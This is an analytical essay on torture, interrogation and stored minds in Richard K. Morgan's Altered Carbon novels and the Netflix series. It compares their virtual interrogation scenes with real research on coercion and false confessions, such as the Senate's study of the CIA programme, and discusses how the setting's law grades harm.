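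Den of Geek called the episode "a rare stumble" and the two stories "inappropriately juxtaposed". It said that each story took the whole episode to make a point that needed half the time, and that the brutality of the torture weakened the grandmother's lesson. Other reviewers liked the dinner. Bleeding Cool welcomed the relief and thought the scene did more for the religious theme than the novel. Wherever I Look thought it was probably Ortega's most interesting scene so far.

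The complaint about length is fair, at least for the clinic, where the same thing happens several times by design. The complaint about the pairing is weaker. In both plots, someone revives a dead person who had no say in it beforehand. Dimi revives Kovacs to get a name from him, and Ortega revives her grandmother because she misses her. Kovacs's captors will not let him stay dead, while the grandmother has to ask Ortega for permission to stay dead and can only hope that Ortega will respect her wish next year. The link is deliberate. TV Tropes points out a cut from Kovacs's burning skull to a decorated one on the dinner table.

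But the skinhead has not agreed to any of this, innocent as the dinner looks. While he is out of his body, the grandmother uses it, as Kovacs uses Ryker's, and fills it with drink and then with drugs from the evidence store. Wherever I Look was appalled that a police officer could do this in the middle of a station. Metawitches joked that Ortega could run a business renting out prisoners over holiday weekends. The show plays the scene for laughs, which come easily because the grandmother is charming. Still, Ortega and the Wei Clinic both treat an unconscious prisoner's body as equipment, and a better case against the pairing would be that the writers hardly seem to notice this.

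### Season 2

The Cinemaholic's *Altered Carbon Season 2 Episode 3* says that by the second season Kovacs, now played by Anthony Mackie, had broken out of virtual reality too often for him or the audience to take it seriously, so the show had to torment him through people he loved.

In "Nightmare Alley", Colonel Carrera connects Kovacs to a machine that extracts memories. According to TV Tropes' recap of the episode, Kovacs's Envoy training defeats the first attempt, which produces only an image of a naked Carrera riding a pink unicorn. Carrera orders more power despite the technicians' warnings, and the training fails. The faces that then appear are Ortega, Elliot, Kawahara and finally Falconer, which is how Carrera learns who his prisoner is (Hart, 2020, *Altered Carbon season 2, episode 3 recap*).

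Carrera then drugs Kovacs and sends him to the Circle, an arena where the public watches executions. It is a physical place, so he cannot will himself out. His executioners wear synthetic bodies made to look like the people in his memories, and they know enough about those people to taunt him. Kovacs realizes in the first round that they are impostors and breaks the neck of the false Ortega, but he cannot bring himself to kill the one who looks like his sister.

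## Whether unlimited pain would make interrogation work

Unlimited pain might force the truth from a captive who knows it, but Kovacs can't answer his captors' questions because they have mistaken him for Ryker. Yet interrogators in both the novel and the series assume that a captive who cannot die must eventually tell the truth. In the series, the clinic's manager says that "everyone breaks."

### What virtual changes

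Virtual does solve some of a torturer's practical problems. The captive's death no longer ends the questioning, and the captive's real body has no injuries to show a court. In 1936 the US Supreme Court reversed the convictions of three men who had confessed under beatings. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on false confessions, treats the case as a turning point for American policing. If the beatings had happened in virtual, the men would have had no marks on them.

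Virtual interrogation also gives captors more time. A prisoner whose secret will be useless by Friday normally has to hold out only until then. At 240 to one, the middle estimate for the novel, each real day lasts 240 days for a prisoner in virtual, so holding out is much less likely to work. This is probably the biggest advantage virtual gives an interrogator, but it only helps with captives who have a secret.

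Virtual interrogation does not help the interrogator tell a captive who doesn't know the answer from one who is withholding it, since both say "I don't know". It also doesn't stop captives from making something up to end the pain, and more pain gives them more reason to do so. In July 2002, the CIA was planning the interrogation of Abu Zubaydah, its first detainee after the attacks of 11 September. Somebody with experience of the US military's training for capture warned the agency that "the prisoner may say anything to avoid further pain". The warning appears in UC Davis' *The Interrogation of Abu Zubaydah*, an extract from the US Senate's study of the CIA programme.

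### A hundred captives

Suppose captors want a courier's name and hold 100 people in virtual, 10 of whom know it. The captors torture all 100 until each has given a name. Even if the 10 who know the name tell the truth, the other 90 answers are guesses or inventions. More pain does not change that share, because those 90 people still don't know the name.

The captors might have done better with less pressure. Suppose that under milder questioning, five of the people who know the name give it and five of the others make one up. Half of the ten answers are right. If the captors then force everybody to talk, they gain five more true answers and 85 more false ones, so only a tenth of the answers are right.

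The captors also lose a clue about who knows the name. While some captives are still silent, the fact that one has talked may be weak evidence that he knows something. If everyone breaks, as the manager says, talking is no evidence at all, and the chance that any particular captive knows the name is still one in ten, as it was at the start.

Sometimes nobody knows the answer to an interrogator's question. Kassin and colleagues recount that 55 people confessed during the Salem witch trials of 1692, after interrogations that included beatings and sleep deprivation, though none of them could have been a witch.

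### The Senate's study of the CIA

The fullest record of coercion in modern interrogation is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). The CIA held at least 119 people and used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques on at least 39 of them. According to the findings published in Reuters' *U.S. Senate report on CIA practices*, seven of the 39 produced no intelligence in CIA custody, and several detainees made things up. At least 26 of the 119 did not meet the CIA's own standard for detention. The CIA held two of those 26 because it had linked them to al-Qaeda based solely on what a detainee made up under these techniques.

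Abu Zubaydah's case resembles Kovacs's in one important way, because CIA headquarters believed he knew about the next attack. The coercive phase began on 4 August 2002, after he had spent 47 days in complete isolation. That delay is strange if headquarters thought an attack was imminent. He kept saying he had nothing more to tell. By the sixth day the team on site thought he probably didn't know about the next attack, and the following day they called it "highly unlikely" that he did. Headquarters still believed he was holding back and told them to continue. The coercion ended on 23 August, and the staff at the site concluded that he had been telling the truth.

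A cable from the site nevertheless recommended the interrogation as a template for others, because it had made the team confident that he was hiding nothing. This is the best argument that coercion can tell ignorance from resistance. But the team had reached much the same view within a week, and headquarters had not believed them. Since headquarters treated six days of denials as resistance, it could have done the same with sixty days of them.

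Some of the staff were in tears, and two or three seemed likely to ask for a transfer if the work went on. In virtual, at 240 times real speed, the twenty days would take two hours, and technicians like the ones in the series would see only icons. Real interrogations stop partly because the people carrying them out have had enough, and virtual weakens that limit too.

For the study, committee staff read more than six million pages of CIA records but interviewed nobody, because a criminal investigation was under way and the CIA would not tell its employees to take part. The Republican members withdrew for the same reason. The committee's chair, Feinstein (2014), told the Senate in *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation* that her staff had used records made at the time and transcripts of earlier interviews. They checked 20 successes that the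 CIA had credited to the techniques, and she said none held up. She also said the study does not claim that detainees never gave intelligence.

In its reply, the CIA (2013) insisted that the programme as a whole had produced unique intelligence that saved lives. It took no position on whether other methods would have produced the same information, calling the answer "unknowable". It also admitted that it had never done a comprehensive, independent analysis of whether the techniques worked.

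The Republican minority on the Senate Intelligence Committee went further and listed cases. They wrote that information from Abu Zubaydah on 20 August 2002, during the coercive phase, led directly to raids on al-Qaeda safe houses three weeks later. They also wrote that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, after similar treatment, picked out a photograph of an Ohio truck driver, who pleaded guilty after the FBI questioned him.

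The minority may be right about some of these cases. People who know things do sometimes reveal them under torture, and the example of the hundred captives assumes that all ten who know something do. But a man who knows where the safe houses are can still know nothing about the next attack, which is what headquarters had ordered the coercion to find out about.

### Stress, memory and experiments

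Extreme stress may also make people who know the answer less able to recall it accurately. Shane O'Mara, a neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin, reviewed research on stress and the brain in 2009. Medical Xpress (2009) quotes him on studies in which Special Forces soldiers were worse at recalling previously learned information after extreme stress. He concluded that severe and prolonged stress harms the brain tissue that supports memory and decision-making. In Scientific American's *How torture may inhibit accurate confessions*, he calls the assumption that such stress leaves memory intact "utterly unsupported by scientific evidence". However, his evidence is indirect, since he did not examine or interview anyone the CIA had interrogated, as Discover's *Neuroscientist Says Torture Produces False Memories and Bad Intel* notes.

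It is hard to say how much of this would apply in virtual. A simulated body has no brain tissue to damage, and its designers could perhaps leave out the stress hormones. But long exposure ruins captives in both the novel and the series. The captors can repair the body as often as they like, but they still gradually damage the memory they want information from.

Nobody can ethically run a controlled experiment on torture, so psychologists compare milder methods. *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) combined 29 experiments in which the researchers knew who was guilty. Most of the suspects were American college students. In the accusatorial approach, the questioner presumes guilt, rejects denials, exaggerates the evidence or hints at leniency. In the information-gathering approach, the questioner builds rapport,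 asks for a full account and then tests it against the evidence.

The odds of a false confession were 4.41 times as high in accusatory interviews as in information-gathering ones, with a wide margin of error (1.77 to 10.97). If 10 in 100 innocent people would confess in an information-gathering interview, that ratio implies about 33 in 100 would confess in an accusatory one. Accusatory interviews also produced fewer true confessions, though that difference could be due to chance. An older meta-analysis that Schell-Leugers (2026) cites was more favorable to accusation, and found that both approaches drew more true confessions than direct questioning did. Both reviews found that accusation increased false confessions.

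These experiments tested students with little at stake and sought confessions, while the clinic wants information. They suggest which way pressure pushes people, but they cannot show how far torture would push them. Evans and Meissner (2013) came closer to the clinic's problem with an experiment modelled on intelligence-gathering, in which the gentler approach produced more relevant information than accusation. Outside the laboratory, *Humane Interrogation Strategies Are Associated With Confessions, Cooperation, and Disclosure* (Bettens, Cleary and Bull, 2024) reports that association among incarcerated people in the United States, though it may partly arise because interrogators are kinder to suspects who are already cooperating.

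In May 2021, a group of experts turned this research into guidance, the Association for the Prevention of Torture's *Principles on Effective Interviewing for Investigations and Information Gathering* (2021). Known as the Méndez Principles after Juan Méndez, a former UN Special Rapporteur on Torture, they aim to replace coercive interrogation with interviews based on rapport. They are a judgment based on existing research, law and ethics, and don't add new evidence. Practice has been slow to change. Russano, evaluating an interviewing course in 2026, notes that accusatorial tactics have lasted for decades in North America despite a scientific consensus about their dangers.

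At 240 to one, an interrogator in virtual could spend a month getting to know a captive in three hours of real time. Defenders of coercion could then no longer argue, as they often do, that rapport takes too long.

### Checking the answers

A torturer could reply that he doesn't need to trust an answer he can check. If a captive gives him the combination to a safe, he can try it. If the captors of the hundred could test each name, they would find the courier after about nine tests on average. They might not need to test the names, because the ten people who know will all give the same one, while the others should invent different names.

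Coercion works best when the captive certainly knows the answer and the captor can check it at once. Kovacs has both advantages when he forces Jerry to lead him to the clinic, since Jerry obviously knows where it is and Kovacs will see whether they have arrived. Kovacs's own captors can't be certain that he knows the answers, and they can't immediately check what he tells them.

Checking a confession also requires evidence from outside the interrogation. Kassin and colleagues list four ways investigators have proved confessions false: the crime never happened, the suspect could not have committed it, somebody else did, or forensic tests cleared the suspect. None of these depends on questioning the suspect harder. Without such evidence, experience does little to help police judge whether a confession is true. Catlin and colleagues describe a study in which police officers and students watched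 prisoners each give one true confession and one invented one. The officers were more confident than the students but no better at identifying the true confessions.

Agreement between captives can also mislead. Alceste, Jones and Kassin (2020), in *Facts Only the Perpetrator Could Have Known*, studied contamination, in which an interrogator gives away details that a suspect can then repeat in a confession. They expected both innocent and guilty suspects to repeat such details. If the captors let slip the name of a man they suspect, many of the ninety will name him, and the captors may take their agreement as proof.

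### Asking a restored mind again

Stored minds make another kind of check possible. The captors could record a captive on arrival, question her, then restore her from the recording and question her again. She would not remember her earlier answer, so she could not simply repeat it. If the pianist gives three different names for the courier in three sessions, at least two are false. No real interrogator can do this, and it would expose some invented answers that might otherwise send the captors after an innocent person.

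It would not expose all of them. She begins each session as the same person in the same state, so she may give the same false name every time, perhaps an old teacher's, and the captors would then believe it. If she gives three different names, she may know nothing, or she may be protecting a fourth. A captive with a well-rehearsed cover story could also pass by repeating it.

Even a perfect lie detector would only show the captors that a captive doesn't know the answer. They could restore Kovacs a thousand times without learning Ryker's secrets from him. Every comparison also adds suffering. If the captors question each of the hundred captives ten times, 900 of the 1,000 interrogations are of people who know nothing. The captives don't remember earlier sessions, but they feel each one in full.

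Restoring would be far more useful to an interrogator who didn't use pain. If he asked a question badly, he could start again and ask it better, or he could open the second conversation with something he learned in the first. Feinstein told the Senate that interrogators got good intelligence when they built rapport and knew enough to confront detainees with facts. Repeated restores would give an interrogator plenty of practice at building rapport and more facts to use each time.

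### Whether the clinic wants an answer

Perhaps the torturer does not need an answer. In *The Body in Pain* (1985), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues that people mistake the question for the motive for torture. In her view, the prisoner's pain serves to display the regime's power, while the question makes the cruelty look purposeful and the answer makes the prisoner look like a traitor, so it hardly matters whether the answer is true.

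The clinic in the novel does not fit very well with the idea that torturers only want to show their power. It is a secret business with no regime to glorify, and its staff pause to have Kovacs's story checked once he claims to be an Envoy, which they would have less reason to do if they only wanted to show power. Dimi, in the series, fits better because he continues the torture even after Kovacs gives in and says he is Ryker. But his motive is revenge, and he does seem to believe he can get a name.

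The CIA's programme was secret too, and headquarters apparently did think that Abu Zubaydah was hiding something. But the cable that called his interrogation a success described the goal partly as having "broken any will or ability" to resist, which is close to what Scarry describes. The captive may be unable to tell the two motives apart, because an interrogator who takes every denial for resistance and one who never cared about the answer will both carry on after "I don't know".

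## Stored minds in other people's hands

Sarah, Kovacs's partner, is useful to Kawahara only because Kovacs cares about her. She knows nothing that anybody wants to find out, and she is easy to hold because she has been in storage, without a body, since the prologue. Whoever has the recording of a mind decides whether it runs, where, how fast and for how long. In the novels and the series, Kovacs, a crime boss, a lonely hotel and a market full of scrap dealers all have that power at some point.

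### Sarah

Kovacs meets Kawahara in Europe in the twenty-fifth chapter of *Altered Carbon*. She gives him ten days to convince Bancroft that his own death was a suicide. She has already brought Sarah's mind from Harlan's World, and if Kovacs refuses or fails, she will use it to test new methods of virtual interrogation and torture. If he succeeds, she will send Sarah home and pay him. When Kovacs tries to attack her, Trepp puts a gun to his head.

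An ordinary kidnapper has to feed his hostage, guard her and keep the neighbours from hearing her. She may escape or fall ill, and the longer he waits, the more likely somebody is to find the house. Kawahara can leave Sarah's recording in a drawer for ten days or ten years without these worries. Sarah isn't awake to plan anything, and nobody will miss her because nobody expects to hear from a person in storage.

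An ordinary kidnapper who kills his hostage has nothing left to bargain with, but Kawahara can torture Sarah to death in virtual, reset her and still have a hostage. TV Tropes describes a machine in the trilogy called the anatomiser, which takes a living body apart over several days and must work to keep the victim alive and conscious. Torture in virtual needs no such precautions and can continue indefinitely.

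Virtual interrogation does cost money. In a speech that TV Tropes quotes, Kawahara says that using up a real woman in her brothels is cheaper than running the virtual equivalent, because "real human flesh is cheaper than a machine." But she presumably owns the machines already, and the tests make her threat more believable, because she would learn whether her new methods work even if her demand failed. Most kidnappers gain nothing by hurting the hostage at that point, so the family can hope that they won't bother.

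In *Altered Carbon*, Ortega suggests going through the law, but Kovacs doubts that this would be fast or effective enough. At 240 to one, Sarah would experience eight months if the police took a day to get a warrant.

The arrangement has a flaw even for Kawahara. If a kidnapper returns the pianist's stack to her family, they can never be sure that he hasn't kept a copy. They wouldn't have that worry if he had released a living hostage. Kovacs therefore has less reason to trust a bargain over Sarah than he would if she had a body, and more reason to get rid of Kawahara.

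He ends up doing that, but it is difficult because Kawahara also has a backup. He promises her a story that will satisfy Bancroft, in which Bancroft caught the Rawling virus in a virtual brothel and shot himself to keep it out of his next body. Kawahara loves the idea and supplies the virus. Irene, Elizabeth's mother and a skilled hacker, later uses it to ruin Kawahara's backup, and Kovacs destroys Kawahara's stack with a grenade.

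Kovacs had assured Ortega that no innocent people would be hurt. But to make the story convincing, he and Irene infect an existing virtual brothel, and the virus kills the artificial intelligence that runs it. TV Tropes notes that the brothel had links to organised crime and that nobody much cares about the death. Kovacs, who is trying to save another mind that depends on a machine, feels a little guilty.

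### Lizzie Elliot and the hotel

In the series, Lizzie's mind is already running when Kovacs meets her father, Vernon, in the second episode. Simkl's *Altered Carbon season 1 episode 2 Recap and FAQ* describes her as trapped in a traumatic loop in virtual. According to Wherever I Look, Vernon blames Laurens Bancroft, who he believes became violent with her at a brothel. The Wei Clinic also used Helminth, its parasite program, on her.

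Restarting Lizzie doesn't heal her, because her stack recorded the damage. A richer family might have restored her from a remote backup made before the attack, but Vernon has only her stack.

In the third episode, Kovacs brings Lizzie to Poe, the artificial intelligence that runs his hotel. Poe is modelled on Edgar Allan Poe and replaces the Hendrix, the hotel in the novel. He treats Lizzie with psychosurgery, the setting's term for working on a mind in virtual. The treatment is a kindness to her, but it also helps Kovacs. Metawitches' *Altered Carbon Season 1 Episode 3* (2018) points out that it takes a lot of attention, which Poe can spare because he is lonely, and that it frees Vernon to back Kovacs up at Bancroft's party.

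Poe has the same control over Lizzie that the clinic had. He chooses what she experiences and who may visit. In the fourth episode, while Dimi is torturing Kovacs across town, Poe tells Vernon that it is too early for him to see her, according to the summary on IMDb. They meet in the sixth. Metawitches' *Altered Carbon Season 1 Episode 6* (2018) recounts how Lizzie tells her father that she was lost in a dark forest full of monsters, and that she screamed and he never came. Poe throws him out of the simulation. Vernon is furious about this and about learning that Poe has been teaching her to hit people. Poe replies that self-defence training helps survivors when combined with psychosurgery and trauma therapy.

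Virtual suits this kind of treatment for much the same reasons it suits torture. A reset healed Dimi's arm so that it could be broken again, but it could also let Lizzie lose a fight and try again unhurt. Changing the speed of simulated time can also help. TV Tropes says that fast simulations in the novels allow a course of psychotherapy to finish in hours, whereas Lizzie's treatment is slower and takes up most of the season. The site also mentions a starship that slows its passengers down so that a voyage of decades feels like a month. Morgan's novels also have virtual wards where wounded soldiers wait for a body.

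Lizzie could hardly have agreed to Poe's treatment in her condition. Nobody checks his work, and Vernon can't stay in the room without his permission, so she is lucky that Poe, the AI who runs the hotel, is kind.

The treatment does help Lizzie. Wherever I Look's *altered carbon season 1 episode 8 clash by night recap review* welcomes her embracing her parents and regaining some control over her life, but acknowledges that actresses such as Jessica Chastain object to plots in which a woman emerges stronger from abuse. By the ninth episode, Poe fears that he has led her down the wrong path, and Kovacs tells him that being reborn is a violent journey. Wherever I Look's *altered carbon season 1 episode 9 rage in heaven recap review* calls Lizzie better but "not necessarily fixed", and compares her with the series' version of Kawahara, who also felt abandoned and found her strength through violence.

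The last episode gives Poe good reason to worry. Lizzie gets a synthetic body, reshapes it to look like the one she was born with, and breaks a guard's neck. On the way to Kawahara's quarters, she puts a knife through the stack of a customer who is deep in something called the Iridium Experience. Metawitches' *Altered Carbon Season 1 Episode 10* (2018) jokes that the therapy worked wonders and suspects that she somehow picked up Envoy training in virtual. The guard was in her way, but the customer was no threat to her. Unless he has a backup, he is permanently dead, whereas Lizzie could be re-sleeved. The scene invites viewers to cheer, and many probably will after what she has been through, but killing a harmless stranger is an odd sign of recovery.

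Poe remains attached to her in the second season. Ready Steady Cut's *Altered Carbon season 2, episode 4 recap* (2020) reports that he plays a recording of her to say goodbye before he reboots himself. He presumably expects to lose his memories of her.

Elizabeth, her counterpart in the novel, gets no therapist and stays in storage. Kovacs uses her to recruit her mother, Irene. He offers Irene a chance to hurt Bancroft and suggests that, now she is out of storage herself, she might find the money to bring her daughter back. This is uncomfortably close to what Kawahara does with Sarah, although Kovacs offers hope rather than a threat.

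Unlike Kawahara, Kovacs doesn't hold Elizabeth, and he more than keeps his side of the bargain. At the end he gives the family almost all of his reward, with no conditions, so that they can re-sleeve her. TV Tropes quotes his explanation to Irene, who can hardly believe it: "I wanted something clean to come from all of this." But if Elizabeth comes out of storage feeling as she did when she went in, she will wake up believing she is still being murdered, and she may need somebody like Poe after all.

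### Soldiers by the kilogram

Some families in the trilogy wear a dead relative's stack on a necklace while they save up to rent the relative a body for a holiday together, according to TV Tropes. In *Broken Angels*, which is set during a war on the planet Sanction IV, dealers at the Soul Market move dead soldiers' stacks with cargo loaders and sell them by weight.

Kovacs has joined an expedition to claim an abandoned Martian starship and needs soldiers for it, so he and his partners buy ten kilograms of stacks there. Seven of the people stored in them get bodies. The rest are wastage, which people in the trade plan for. If a stack weighs twenty grams, which seems heavy for something Kovacs compares to a cigarette butt in *Altered Carbon*, the purchase contains five hundred people.

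Nobody at the market tortures these soldiers or has anything against them, and they feel nothing because their minds aren't running. But they have lost any say in whether they live again, which now depends on what a stranger wants to buy. Kawahara argues in her speech that human life can't be worth much because there are always more people. The dealers apparently share this view, though they aren't especially cruel.

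The seven who do get bodies are unlucky too. Matthias Hand, the executive in charge of the expedition, leaks information that leads the rebels to drop a nuclear bomb on a nearby city. The blast clears the enemy from the site, but its radiation slowly kills the team's new bodies. A revived soldier could perhaps turn the job down, but he would risk going back on the pile.

Kovacs ought to recognise the position of the soldiers he buys for his team, because he has been in it. *Reflections of Transhumanism in Richard K. Morgan's Takeshi Kovacs Trilogy*, an article in a Turkish journal, observes that large companies and a rich businessman put his digitised mind into new bodies and use it against his will. Bancroft took him out of storage because he needed a detective.

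### Kovacs as captor

Kovacs first tortures a stored mind in *Altered Carbon* itself, not long after the clinic. The severed head he took from there contained the mind of Miller, the surgeon, and he has been keeping the head in a fridge. He has Miller's mind started in virtual to learn the layout of Head in the Clouds, Kawahara's airship brothel, and how to get aboard.

Miller is smug at first because he assumes the police are holding him. He becomes less smug when Kovacs explains that everybody thinks he is dead and nobody knows where he is. Police custody, even in Bay City, would have meant some rules and perhaps a lawyer. Miller still refuses to talk. Several copies of Miller in surgical scrubs then appear and close in on him. Kovacs tosses him a phone and tells him to call when he is ready.

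The Hendrix runs the torture and warns Kovacs that Miller will lose his sanity after half an hour. Miller cracks after 21 minutes, which could be eight hours to three weeks for him, depending on which of the novel's ratios of virtual to real time applies.

Kovacs has Miller tortured for 21 minutes, though he is more careful than his own torturers were. He has chosen a captive who very probably knows the answer, given him a way to make it stop, and worked out roughly when the damage will become permanent. He also knows better than almost anyone what he is doing to Miller. But he is more troubled by the questioning afterwards, because it could create a new mind. He has the hotel run a simulation of himself to question Miller, and he allows the hotel no freedom in shaping it, in case it becomes self-aware. Otherwise, he feels, he would be no better than Kawahara or Bancroft.

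By *Woken Furies* he has given up these precautions. He is back on Harlan's World, where a religious order, the Knights of the New Revelation, has killed a woman he once loved and her daughter after the woman broke its rules about re-sleeving. Her executioners dropped both stacks into the sea so that nobody could bring either of them back. Kovacs goes after the priests. The blog post *current reading woken furies* (faustusnotes, 2011) describes him living cheaply in a poor-quality body for years while he carries out "an extended mission of extermination and torture."

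Besides killing the priests, Kovacs has some of their stacks used in animal fights, where they are torn apart repeatedly and soon go feral and insane, according to TV Tropes. The wiki cites no page for this, but a review by Deeds, *Woken Furies by Richard K. Morgan*, also mentions the fighting pits, where exotic animals fight humans. Kovacs seems to have chosen the punishment deliberately, since the priests killed a woman over re-sleeving and he re-sleeves them as animals.

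The clinic's staff stopped when Kovacs gave them a reason to, and Miller had a phone to offer, but the priests have nothing. Kovacs isn't asking them anything, so no answer can end what he is doing to them. Madness, which he avoided with Miller, doesn't end it either.

A defender of Kovacs could argue that the priests are murderers whom no court on Harlan's World was likely to punish, but a priest who has gone feral presumably no longer knows what he did. Morgan, quoted on TV Tropes, says the first novel came from an argument with a Buddhist about karma. He thought it unfair that people should suffer for the crimes of a past life they can't remember, since in effect somebody else had lived it. By that reasoning, Kovacs is soon torturing a creature that has done nothing wrong.

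In Penguin Random House's *Interview with Richard K. Morgan, author of Woken Furies*, Morgan calls Kovacs's campaign "a vendetta of unrelieved savagery" and doubts whether Kovacs is still quite sane. But he also says he has no time for religion, and that anyone who preaches a subordinate role for women is a barbarian. Morgan chose victims he dislikes and most readers will find hard to pity, which makes the cruelty easier to accept than it should be.

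Going through virtual torture has not turned Kovacs against torture in general. His days in the clinic seem to have taught him mainly how well it works. He does hate it when it happens to people he cares about. In *Broken Angels*, when a mercenary unit sets out to torture one of his team to death in public, he slaughters the unit, including soldiers who TV Tropes says had nothing to do with it. The wiki traces his rage at men who mistreat women to his father, who beat his mother.

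### Who could have stopped it

| Whose mind | Who controls it | Why | Who could have stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | Kawahara | To make Kovacs obey | Trepp |
| Lizzie, in Poe's care | Poe | To treat her | Poe himself, or Kovacs, who brought her |
| Dead soldiers | Dealers, then Kovacs and his partners | To sell, then to staff an expedition | The armies, the dealers or the buyers |
| Miller | Kovacs | To get into Head in the Clouds | The Hendrix |
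| The priests | Kovacs | Revenge | Kovacs, or the people running the fights |

The captives can do nothing, and the police and the families can do very little. Ortega knows about Sarah but can't get to her in time, and nobody is looking for Miller. Most of the people who could step in work for or do business with whoever has the recording.

Trepp shows that defying an employer is possible when she turns on Kawahara at the climax. The Hendrix has a similar choice. It complains to Kovacs that the authorities could punish it severely for what it is doing to Miller, but carries on because Kovacs is its only customer.

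Kovacs benefits from the excuse of only doing a job, but he won't accept it from anyone else. When Kawahara tells him that the clinic staff he killed were only doing their jobs, he replies that they should have picked a different job.

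## What the law counts as harm when bodies can be replaced

The Bay City police can do little about a stolen recording like Sarah's, but they deal with damaged bodies every day. The law they enforce grades violence by whether the victim can come back. According to Nussbaum's summary of the novel, injuring or killing a sleeve counts as organic damage, and only destroying a stack counts as real death. Ortega's unit is called Organic Damage.

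### Organic damage and real death

The crime figures don't show how many victims died, because "organic damage" covers both beatings and killings. In *Altered Carbon*, Kovacs asks a computer for the most violent street in Licktown. It gives him a few blocks of Nineteenth Street, with 53 cases of organic damage in the past year and 177 drug arrests, 122 of which involved minor organic damage.

If a murder victim's stack survives, she can tell the police who killed her, testify at the trial and then sue the killer for the cost of a new sleeve. TheWrap's *‘Altered Carbon’ Explainer* describes how detectives in the series question victims in virtual, so they don't need to find her a body first. Detectives in Bay City can usually ask a victim what she saw, while those in most crime fiction have to work it out.

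The cost of a sleeve is a poor measure of what the killer did, though. Suppose one man shoots the pianist from behind, and she dies before she hears the gun. Another takes an hour to kill her and tells her at each stage what he will do next. A judge might give the second man a longer sentence, but both men owe her the same sleeve because they destroyed the same body.

The new sleeve doesn't erase her memory of the hour either. Her stack kept recording until she died, so she would wake up with her murder as her most recent memory, and the police would then want her to describe it. Real courts often award money for pain and suffering on top of medical bills. Such an award would at least acknowledge that she had lost more than a body, though it wouldn't remove the memory.

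Making killers pay for the sleeves they destroy also favors the rich. An ordinary sleeve costs a Meth very little, so the threat of a lawsuit will do little to deter him. A victim gets nothing if the killer is poor or unidentified, as in the case of Elizabeth Elliott, whose father has nobody to sue.

Remote backups complicate the grading further. If a killer destroys the stack of someone with a backup, the victim can be restored, so the crime arguably falls short of real death. But the restored victim won't remember the killing, because the backup was made before it. Bancroft has been restored this way when the novel begins, and he can't tell the police anything about his own death.

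Torture in virtual fits neither grade of harm. Kovacs dies there several times, but he leaves the clinic with Ryker's body unmarked and his own stack intact. Some other law must cover such torture, since the Hendrix is afraid of punishment for what it does to Miller, but a captive who hasn't lost a sleeve can't sue for the loss of one.

In *Altered Carbon*, Leila Begin, a prostitute whom Bancroft used to visit, tells Kovacs that Miriam Bancroft attacked her out of jealousy and killed her unborn child. Children get their stacks in infancy (at age one in the series), so there was no recording of this child and no stack for Miriam to destroy. The death therefore can't be real death in the legal sense, although it is as final as any in the book. Leila doesn't expect a court to do anything about it, saying that Miriam is "a Meth" and "untouchable."

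### Head in the Clouds

Clients of Head in the Clouds, Kawahara's airship brothel, pay to kill the women who work there. The ship belonged to a fleet that managed storms in the Caribbean until a company's orbital weather-control network replaced it. SuperSummary's study guide to *Altered Carbon* treats the ship's conversion into a brothel as an example of how the rich turn public goods into private pleasures.

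According to Nussbaum, the brothel promises the women that they will wake up afterwards in a body of their choice. The promise is a lie, but if the brothel kept it, a woman would agree to die, a client would kill her, and she would come back in a better body than any court would have awarded her. Nobody would have destroyed a stack, and the brothel would in effect have paid her damages in advance. If the cost of a sleeve measured the harm, she would have nothing left to complain about.

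A woman killed by a brothel client and given a new body would still have gone through the killing, and she would remember it. The client has paid for a real person's fear, which is presumably why a simulated person won't do. Her agreement doesn't count for much, because a woman poor enough to accept once will probably still be poor enough the next time the brothel asks.

Kawahara doesn't keep the promise, because a woman who came back could talk. In the novel *Altered Carbon*, her victims are Catholics, whose faith forbids revival, and the law respects their refusal even when somebody has murdered them. Kovacs works this out after noticing Ortega's shirt about Resolution 653, the proposal to change that law. A client who kills a Catholic without touching her stack has, on the face of it, committed organic damage, but she is as permanently dead as if he had smashed it. Screen Rant's *Altered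 Carbon Season 1's Ending & Twists Explained* calls the killing at the brothel in the series "real murder" as opposed to sleeve death, which accurately describes its effect.

The promise of a new body fits poorly with the women's faith, because a devout Catholic would refuse it and a woman who accepted it would be a poor Catholic. The series resolves this by making their faith fake. Its Neo-Catholics have a code in their stacks that stops anyone from reviving them, and Kawahara's organisation adds the code to women who never asked for it.

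One of them is Mary-Lou Henchy, who throws herself off the ship after she sees a client kill another woman. According to Refinery29 (2018), she expected to wake up in a new sleeve. The equivalent girl in the novel falls into the sea while trying to escape, but Mary-Lou jumps because she believes, like everyone around her, that bodies can be replaced. She thinks dying will let her get out and tell somebody.

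Van Maaren (2019) observes in *Technological Entanglement in an Age of Somatic Transformation* that the women who promote Head in the Clouds also take part in the myth around it. This helps the promise of coming back keep its appeal, because women who believe it promote the place much more convincingly than they would if they were lying.

Killing real women costs Kawahara less than running virtual ones only as long as none of the victims can testify. A single witness could close the ship and send its clients to prison, which would cost her more than the simulations.

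### Resolution 653

Ortega explains the resolution to Kovacs early in *Altered Carbon*. Prosecutors in Bay City want to subpoena their most important witness, a Catholic woman in storage, and the case has gone to the UN Court. The Vatican says she is already dead and in the hands of God, and calls the attempt blasphemy. Ortega blames the Church for nearly two and a half thousand years of oppression and complains that it has opposed every major advance in medicine for the last five hundred.

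The case for the resolution is strong, mostly because of what happens at Head in the Clouds. The law spares Catholics from revival out of respect for their beliefs, but this also gives murderers a reason to choose them as victims. The exemption endangers other people too. If a dead woman could name her killer, he might not get the chance to kill again, and his next victim may have no religious views at all. Courts already compel unwilling living witnesses to testify.

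Testifying usually takes a living witness an afternoon, but according to TheWrap, Neo-Catholics believe that reviving the dead essentially condemns them to Hell. No conviction could justify that if the belief is correct, and even if it is mistaken, the state has still done to a murdered woman what she feared most, when she could no longer object.

No one can get the dead woman's permission either, because asking her would require bringing her back, which by her own beliefs would already harm her. The Bay City case is especially hard because she died under the old rule and had every reason to think she would stay dead. Catholics who die after the resolution passes will at least have known about it.

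Even a witness with no religious objection may find testifying cruel. When she wakes, her most recent memories are of the last moments of her life, and the court wants her to dwell on them and describe them. Afterwards somebody has to find her a body or turn her off, and by then she may not want to be turned off.

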